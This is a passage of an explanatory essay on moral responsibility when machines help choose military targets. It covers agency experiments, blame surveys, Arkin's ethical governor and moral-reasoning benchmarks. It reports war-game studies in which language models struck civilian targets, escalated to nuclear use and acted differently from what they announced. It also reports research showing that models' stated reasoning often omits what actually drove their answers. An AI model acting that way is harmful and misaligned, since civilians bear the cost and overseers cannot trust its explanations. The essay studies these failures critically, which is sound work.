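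Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract reportedly rules out using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the 2023 directive does not require a human to approve each attack. If that directive is the only policy that applies, the clause may permit much of what Anthropic refused. The department can also change its own policy without asking OpenAI.

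A company's terms are a weak substitute for law because the customer can turn to another supplier and the victims of a strike are not parties to the contract. Amodei's warning might still matter in a later trial. If an officer let a language model choose targets and it attacked civilians, the warning would make it harder for her to claim that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. But to convict her at the ICC, prosecutors would have to persuade the judges that knowing of a serious risk is enough.

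## Experiments on people: operators who share decisions with machines, and observers who assign blame

Treaties and military directives rely on people to exercise judgement over weapons. Psychologists can test whether people do so when a machine advises them. Some psychologists have asked civilians, cadets and officers to attack simulated targets or give real electric shocks, and measured what they did and how responsible they felt. Others have described a strike to members of the public and asked whom they blamed.

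### Measuring whether an act feels like one's own

Many of these experiments measure the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. This differs from moral agency, since a man who shoots at passing cars for fun may feel entirely in control and care about no moral reason. But a soldier who doesn't experience a shot as her own act may be less inclined to ask whether she should fire it.

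The simplest method is to ask people how responsible they feel, but they may not answer honestly. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the 1960s, 65% of volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Participants said they were only following orders. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out that people who say this may be playing down their agency to escape blame.

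Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse applied to the brain, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. This measure is also harder to fake, since few participants would guess what their estimates are used to measure.

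The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues used this measure in 2016 to study orders. Volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim", and the agent could earn a little extra money by giving the victim a painful shock. In some trials the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter told her which key to press. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one experiment, agents estimated the delay at 367 milliseconds on average when they chose and 426 milliseconds when they obeyed. The brain's electrical response to the tone was also weaker under orders. Caspar takes this as a sign that people process the outcome of an act less fully when someone has told them to do it.

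*Only giving orders?*, a later study of the same effect, concluded that the result could not be explained by the extra instruction distorting people's estimates. A difference of 59 milliseconds shows that orders changed how people experienced the act, but nobody knows how to convert it into an amount of felt responsibility, let alone actual responsibility.

### Soldiers and officers under orders

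Armies train people to obey, so results from civilians may not apply to soldiers. Caspar and colleagues first compared 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 university students, all of them men. Orders lengthened the students' time estimates, as in the 2016 study, but made no detectable difference to the cadets' estimates. It did not matter whether a captain in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

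A second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had trained as officers for about five years. Only the senior cadets gave longer estimates under orders, as the civilian students had. The first-year cadets and the privates again gave similar estimates whether they chose or obeyed.

If someone's estimates are the same under orders as when choosing freely, it could mean that they feel strongly in control in both conditions, or only weakly in control in both. Caspar and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that military life weakens the sense of agency while officer training restores it. Their scores are weak evidence for this, because they compare each person's estimates with that person's own average. They can show whether orders made a difference to someone, but not whether one group felt less agency overall. For example, a cadet who averages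 300 milliseconds in both conditions and one who averages 600 in both would each score about zero.

The brain recordings are better evidence of a difference between the groups, because the researchers did not adjust them in this way. The senior cadets' response to the tone was about 10.9 microvolts when they chose and 10.7 when they obeyed, while the privates' response was 7.8 and 6.9. But the senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate, and education can affect this response. The researchers also compared different people at different career stages. Only a study that followed the same recruits for years could show that training caused the difference.

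Almost nobody in these experiments refused an order, so the results reveal little about the ability to refuse, which matters most for moral agency. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, made refusal easier by telling participants that they did not have to obey. They compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Participants did the task twice in one brain-scanner session, and each time the experimenter gave 80 orders to shock and 40 orders not to. The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians. Those who refused many orders gave moral reasons or mentioned their education, and reported guilt and sadness. When cadets refused to give a shock, they showed a weaker sense of agency than civilians who refused.

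Military habits may not be the only cause of the cadets' greater obedience. Participants earned five cents for each shock. Civilians kept the money, but the cadets' earnings went to a charity of their choice, because the rules forbade them to earn extra income during working hours. Cadets therefore had a moral reason to obey that civilians did not.

The person who gives an order may also feel less agency. In *Only giving orders?*, commanders who told someone else to give a shock had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and pressed the key themselves. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, then tested whether it mattered if a human or a robot carried out the order. Commanders' sense of agency was no stronger than that of people who only passed orders on, and replacing the human with a robot made no difference. A commander who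 launches an autonomous weapon may therefore feel detached from what it does, but these results suggest she might feel about as detached from the actions of a human subordinate.

### Feeling responsible after a machine's advice

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the same Belgian academy to play drone operators. Each trial described a possible target and the risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

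Participants attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it clearly was not. In the morally difficult trials, where both attacking and holding fire could cause harm, they attacked 60% of the time. Their average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It also fell under time pressure, from 73 to 71.

These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and the participants still felt largely responsible. The paper treats the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that people in a hurry rely too much on machines, but it reports no effect of either the AI or time pressure on how often people attacked.

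In another experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, the same four researchers gave cadets an AI that was either aggressive or cautious. Its advice influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either version. But their estimates of the delays suggested a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases. Self-reports and the indirect measure can therefore lead to different conclusions, so anyone who claims that machines reduce "agency" should specify which measure they are relying on.

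*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a similar drone task, tested overreliance more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make those wrong choices when the AI suggested them. Time pressure did not increase this effect, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Participants also appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

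Time pressure may matter less in such tasks because a few extra seconds bring no new information, so the results do not show that hurrying a real targeting team is harmless.

It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible is a mistake. Suppose an army orders an operator to use a well-tested system that recommends an attack on what looks like a command post, and the building turns out to be a clinic. She may be right to feel less responsible than if she had picked the building herself. To show that operators underestimate their responsibility, researchers would first need an account of how responsible the operators are, and they cannot get that from a rating scale.

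### Reversing a decision to kill

How responsible people feel does not show how well they decide. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine could persuade people, none of them soldiers, to change a decision about killing. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

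A robot then gave its own answer. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its answers were random and that it disagreed with them half the time. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. During the task, participants did not learn whether they or the robot had been right.

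| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

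The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, people trusted a life-sized humanoid no more than its image on a screen. Online participants reversed 68% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed by text. Participants were less willing to reverse an answer if they had first identified the people as civilians, which suggests that the prospect of killing innocent people influenced them somewhat even in a simulation.

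Reversing an answer could have been reasonable. Suppose a laboratory participant knows that she is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. By her estimate, the robot will be right and she will be wrong in 0.28 × 0.80 = 22.4% of trials, and she will be right and the robot wrong in 0.72 × 0.20 = 14.4%. She would therefore expect the robot to be right in 22.4 / 36.8 = 61% of their disagreements, so she should change her answer when they disagree. But because the robot was guessing, it was right in only about 28% of disagreements.

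The participants' mistake, then, was to believe the robot was good at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Their only evidence was that the researchers had given them the robot as a partner, which most people would take as a sign that it worked. An army that issues software to its operators sends the same signal. If it doesn't tell them how often the software fails, it can hardly blame them for trusting the software too much.

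Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and call for experiments with trained personnel. The evidence also disappeared before participants had to decide. Real analysts can often look at an image again or compare it with another source, so they may be harder to mislead.

### When operators can check the advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail. Participants could often check the machine's advice. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and less common among those who knew more. The researchers compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

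In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant identified ten aircraft under time pressure. After most answers, the researchers gave advice that they attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and the participant could then change the answer. In the five easier trials, enough of the aircraft was visible for participants to check the advice against a guide.

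When the AI gave advice in these easier trials, it led the cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both percentages are out of all trials with advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and performance in practice rounds.

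The cadets cared more about how well the adviser had been tested than about whether it was an AI. Across all trials, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. The public changed their answers almost equally often in both cases. The cadets were also more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

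Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public sample also came from nine countries, while West Point trains officers for the American army. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who can't do a task themselves have more reason to take advice, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference.

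The experiment also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In the experiment, 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's counted as aversion.

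These figures probably exaggerate aversion, because the analysis seems to include nearly all trials with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But if 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and four-ninths of those trials came with AI advice, there would be about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516.

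The study could not test another form of automation bias, which is failing to act because a system has given no warning. In the radar case, the staff saw no civilian radar on an old list and looked no further. They were not following a false message that the valley was clear of civilian sites. West Point cadets might resist bad advice well and still fail to act when a system gives no warning.

People followed wrong advice much less often in the aircraft experiment than in Holbrook's. The two studies differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that the aircraft was still on the screen, so people could check the advice for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, reports a result consistent with this explanation. Its participants decided whether to shoot, with or without an AI that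 analysed what they saw. In simple situations, where they trusted their own eyes, the AI did not significantly improve or worsen their decisions.

Advice about moral priorities is harder to check, because no guide gives the right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about weighing lives that allowed intermediate answers rather than just two options. About half of the cadets moved towards favouring the greater number when advised to do so, whichever adviser they had. They then heard a recommendation to put civilian protection first, and most of those who had moved changed their minds again, many returning to their original position.

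Some of this influence may be healthy, because a cadet who changes her plan after hearing a good argument for protecting civilians is responding to a moral reason. But if she always follows whichever adviser spoke last, she is only deferring. The cadets mentioned outcomes and the duty to protect, which are moral reasons, but also trust in their teammate. To separate reasoning from deference, an experimenter could give some cadets a good argument and others a bad one for the same recommendation. If the cadets were following reasons, the good argument would change their minds more often.

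### Whom observers blame

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys on how people assign blame for decisions about a missile strike on a terrorist compound where a child was present. In the scenario, an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot either launched the missile or cancelled the strike and risked a terrorist attack.

Many respondents refused to judge the machines morally. While 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, only 51% were about the drone. Those who did make such judgements held the pilot, the AI and the drone to the same standard, and more than 80% said that the missile should be launched. But after learning what each had decided, they assigned blame differently to humans and machines. Malle and colleagues think this is because people more readily see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify his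 decision.

Malle and Scheutz (2021) review this and similar research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and add another explanation. People may excuse a human's decision because they can imagine how the dilemma feels to a human, but they cannot imagine how it feels to a machine. This would help explain the survey results even if the machine had weighed the same considerations as the pilot.

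Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the aircraft morally responsible, and they blamed the humans involved less than they would have without it. They also strongly wanted someone to be punished, as Danaher's retribution gap predicts. Sparrow thought it absurd to punish a machine that cannot suffer. The survey shows that many people do not share his intuition, but that does not make the aircraft a suitable target for punishment.

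Participants who call a machine responsible may mean that it deserves blame, or only that it caused the deaths. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ask separately about causality, blame and foreseeability when an AI contributes to harm. Surveys about weapons need similar distinctions, and should let people answer that a machine is not the kind of thing that can be blamed. Otherwise, a respondent who thinks this about a missile has to give it a low blame rating, the same answer as someone who thinks the missile is slightly to blame.

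Studies outside the military disagree about whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes three experiments with 626 participants. When an agent could divert a runaway trolley to save five people at the cost of one, participants blamed an AI more than a human, whether or not it diverted the trolley. When the agent had to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, participants' judgments depended on whether the agent pushed, not on whether it was an AI. Findings about one kind of dilemma may therefore not apply to another, or to a military strike, which differs from both.

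Blame also depends on who made a mistake. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published a study of how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people reduced the machine's share of the blame. This fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes blame for the system's faults.

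A driver who shares control has a visible duty to intervene, while nobody is supervising Sparrow's aircraft when it attacks. This difference could explain why the car study seems to conflict with Kneer and Christen's finding that an autonomous aircraft partly excuses the humans. If the pattern in the car study holds for weapons, adding an approval button to the munition in the radar case would shift blame towards the operator, even if she had no way to tell the weather radar from a military one. Researchers could test this by describing the same strike with and without the button.

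Even a clear result would not show that she deserved the blame. Survey respondents know only what the researchers tell them, and many would judge her differently after reading the annex about the missing tests. If 80% still blamed her, they might be wrong about what she could have known.

The surveys are more useful for predicting how people will react before an investigation is complete. If the public finds it natural to blame a machine, an air force could announce that the munition malfunctioned and face few further questions. This would benefit the procurement official, because nobody would then have a reason to read the official's annex.

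## Tests of machines: do present systems recognise moral reasons and act on them?

Engineers can test machines much as psychologists test soldiers, by presenting simulated targets and recording the response. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an early attempt to give a weapon the restraint that Arkin thinks soldiers often lack. Their "ethical governor" was designed to block any attack that would break the law of war.

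### A governor made of rules

The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks these statements against prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
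3. It looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, the robot holds its fire.
4. It takes the most effective weapon and estimates the deaths and damage from each point where the robot could release it. If even the least harmful point would do too much damage, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

The governor permits more collateral damage for more important targets, which are ranked on a scale from 1 to 5. It permits low but not medium damage for a target ranked 2, and even high damage for a target ranked 5. Arkin and his colleagues made up these limits for the demonstration.

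They tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the area where the aircraft was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

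The rules worked as written in the scenarios, but the simulation supplied the facts. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately. In the radar case, the governor would have received a statement that the source was an air-defence radar and no statement about civilians, so it would have let the munition dive. The governor also protects only what its designers listed. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, the rule about landmarks would not have stopped the attack.

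The US Army paid for the research. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such projects, so he could not say whether the Pentagon would use his design.

### Two reports that differ in one fact

Experiments can show whether an agent built on a language model would reliably call off the attack in the radar case if it read about the technicians.

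Suppose testers write a one-page intelligence report about a transmitter in the valley. It covers the wind, the aircraft due at dawn, the munition's remaining fuel and a van parked beside the mast. The testers ask the agent only whether to attack and why. They then change what the report says about the van and run each version 100 times, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The results below are invented.

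| What the report says about the van | Attacks in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| It is white and belongs to an air-defence regiment | 95 |
| It is white and belongs to the weather service | 10 |
| It is white and belongs to the national meteorological institute | 60 |
| It is blue and belongs to the weather service | 11 |

The agent apparently responded to a familiar phrase more than to the presence of civilians. Changing one fact between the first and second rows prevented 85 attacks. But when much the same fact was put in different words, in the third row, the agent attacked six times as often as in the second. Testers who had tried only the first two versions would have seen an impressive result and missed the effect of the wording.

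The agent recognises the reason if it mentions the van's owner without being told to look for civilians. It responds to the reason if its decision changes when the fact changes but not when only the wording does. Neither result would show that it acts for the reason, since it might hold fire because technicians could die or because a weather radar isn't worth a munition. The decision would be the same in both cases, so testers would also need evidence about what produced it.

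The munition in the radar case could not take this test because it cannot read. The target recognisers used in weapons are different systems from the language models that researchers test for moral reasoning, so a language model's score is not evidence about them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, similarly separates tools that gather and display battlefield data from newer ones that use language models to propose courses of action. His example of the newer kind is Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operational plans.

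### Competence and imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Julia Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters in practice because a model that gives the right answers for irrelevant reasons may fail when the cases change. According to UAB, one researcher's university, the paper treats proof of competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

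Many tests cannot distinguish a system that recognises moral reasons from one that only predicts human judgements. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match those judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. There is also no agreed alternative. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* says that benchmarks reach different conclusions because each defines moral competence in its own way.

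Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to make the model fail, for example by rewording a scenario, whereas a confirmatory test is designed to find positive evidence of the ability being tested.

A good score still would not show whether a model understands anything, because the model may have seen similar cases during training and be reproducing the usual answer. But learning from text does not rule out understanding, since recruits also learn the law of war largely from other people's words.

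### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on recognition. In the first, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 moral scenarios from published research. Each listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the ordinary people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any measure.

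Published scenarios usually leave out morally irrelevant details, which makes the relevant features easier to identify. The scenarios may also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. The other three did about as well as people.

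The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking. Their statistical model gives each system a score that can be converted into how often judges would prefer its answers to human ones, with 50% being a tie. Claude's score of −0.35 corresponds to about 41%, and GPT-4o's best score in the first experiment, 0.33, to about 58%.

The comparison was also uneven. The researchers used each model's first answer but chose the best of several human answers. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the new scenarios, which may have helped that model avoid the decline. The judges were members of the public who did not rate professional philosophers above ordinary people, so they may have been judging how persuasive an answer sounded. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they do not overturn the finding that hidden features are harder for some models to identify.

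*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. It contains 1,000 scenarios, some in which an AI advises a person and others in which it acts on its own. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, with at least 20 for each scenario. A criterion might require the model to mention a particular person's interests or to weigh two duties against each other. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

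Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases to test whether the criteria favoured one verdict. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which is not a significant difference.

On average, the 14 models in the benchmark's results table met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing them logically. In a case about using AI to help with mental health, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to mention the patients. A targeting agent with the same weakness might discuss fuel, weather and enemy air defences at length without mentioning the technicians.

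These scores depend on what a model writes down as well as what it can recognise. In the main scoring, the largest model was not the best in any of the five model families that *MoReBench* compares. The paper suggests that smaller models may spell out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. After the scores were corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five. Developers also tend to release only summaries of their private models' reasoning, so a low score may partly reflect a short summary.

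Both studies told the models that they were dealing with a moral question, or made it obvious. An officer who asks an agent to find radars in a valley does not also ask it to list the valley's morally relevant features. A test of whether agents recognise moral reasons in military work would have to give them an ordinary task and see whether they raised the danger to civilians unprompted.

### Changing the decision

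Drinkall tested what models do when the morally relevant fact is already obvious. In each of 90 simulations, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. These included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, on five dual-use targets, such as railway stations, and on five civilian targets, including a refugee camp, a hospital and a religious gathering.

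| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation contains 252 choices, because six countries each take three actions per turn for 14 turns. Strikes on civilian targets made up about 1.4% of LLaMA's choices and 0.4% of Gemini's. These shares are small, but an officer who deliberately bombed a refugee camp once in every 70 decisions would be a war criminal. The option named the camp, so the models could not have mistaken it for a military base, and any moral reasons they recognised did not reliably stop them from choosing the strike.

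Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each type of strike would kill. For strikes on dual-use and civilian targets, the average rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Escalation does not make a hospital full of patients a lawful target, although it may make a railway station more valuable to the enemy.

The simulations included a rough test of whether decisions stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, changing nothing else. The region had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, although a small effect could easily go undetected with only ten simulations per model in each region. It did affect strikes on dual-use targets. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, although nothing in the scenario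 justified the difference.

Drinkall did not vary individual facts about a target, such as whether a station was full of commuters, so his study cannot show whether the models would have spared the station because of the commuters. He also used publicly available models, whereas armies may use modified ones, such as Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from a Meta model. Drinkall thinks some of the risks could remain after such retraining. *WARBENCH* (2026) likewise uses extreme scenarios to look for models' blind spots about international law.

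Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war.

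GPT-5.2 was restrained in the nine games with no stated deadline. The median of its highest moves was 175, below any use of nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six out of eight. A deadline may give a leader a reason to act sooner, but it does not make the people who would be bombed matter less. If GPT-5.2's restraint came from concern for them, that concern was not enough to restrain it when waiting meant defeat.

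Payne suggests that training on human preferences gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit. He concludes that developers should test models with and without time pressure, because a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in the other. However, the games with deadlines also involved different crises, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the crises.

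At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

Nobody knows how people would have played these games. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But the models in Payne's games were also playing characters. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly repeating its instructions when it wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic asset. Claude justified one attack by writing that "the scenario explicitly states" that the opportunity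 might not return, which suggests that it was treating the crisis as an exercise. A model might behave differently if it believed the deaths were real, but nobody can safely test this.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the final turn and wrote that they would be "strictly limited to military targets". Payne takes such statements as signs of a real constraint, since GPT-5.2 never threatened civilian populations, while Gemini did. He may be right, but GPT-5.2 could also have expressed concern for civilians without that concern affecting its choice.

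The models' announcements to their opponents are even weaker evidence. Their actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time on average, and Gemini's only half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level moves, but most of its more serious moves went beyond what it had announced. These figures show that a commander should not rely on a model's public promise of restraint, although they do not show that the models' private reasoning was false, because bluffing was allowed.

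*MoReBench* compared the quality of models' written reasoning with that of their final answers. After correcting for length, it found that models with better reasoning tended to give better answers (a correlation of 0.47), but with only 14 models this could be due to chance. Even a strong correlation would not show that the reasoning produced the answer, because a more capable model could do better at both even if it wrote the reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached.

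A better method is to change something that should not affect a model's answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions any effect it had. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

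Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, they added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. The written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Testers could adapt this method to the report about the van by adding the sentence "The colonel expects a strike by dawn". Suppose the agent attacks the weather service's radar in 10 of 100 runs without that sentence and in 50 of 100 with it, but mentions only the transport aircraft in its explanations. The explanations would then omit a cause of about 40 of the attacks. An investigator who relied on them would blame a misjudged military advantage and not learn that the agent was deferring to rank.

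Researchers can also compare a model's explanation of its reasoning with its internal computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, instead of the process the researchers had traced.

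They also changed the model's internal state directly. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features helped produce the answer.

The same technique might show why an agent spares the weather radar. Testers could look for features that become active when a report mentions civilians, suppress those features, and rerun the scenario. If the agent then attacked, the danger to civilians had probably influenced its earlier decision. If it attacked only when they suppressed features that represent the target's military value, it had probably been saving ammunition. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,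 and an army that rents a model through a cloud service may have no access to the model's internal workings.

Even proof that a fact about civilians caused the decision would not prove moral agency. Arkin's governor passes this test. When it blocks an attack near a hospital, it shows the operator which prohibition applied, and that prohibition did cause the block. But the governor does not understand why hospitals matter, and it cannot protect one that nobody has entered into its data. Whether a language model that passed the test would understand any better depends partly on the unresolved dispute about consciousness.

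An engineer could combine the two systems, using a language model to search reports for civilians and a governor to block attacks on them. The governor's log would accurately record which rule had stopped an attack. But if the language model missed the six technicians, no rule would block the attack, and the log would show only that the governor had detected no violation.

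## Case reports: who answered for strikes in which machines took part?

Arkin's simulated governor could show which rule had stopped an attack. After a real strike, the army that fired usually holds whatever its machines recorded, and everyone else must rely on wreckage, satellite images and what officials are willing to tell reporters. The account of each strike below covers what the machine did, what people decided and knew, who had to answer for the deaths, and how well outsiders have established the facts. Two American attacks in Afghanistan serve as a baseline because people chose both targets.

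### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 shells at a hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, had given American forces its coordinates. The crew was looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and then a data link failed.

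The plane had moved away to avoid a missile threat, so when the crew entered the coordinates of the right building, the targeting system pointed at an empty field. The crew searched nearby for a building that matched a verbal description and found the hospital. After the plane returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but by then the crew trusted the description more. Just before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the hospital. Staff there had access to the list of protected sites but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

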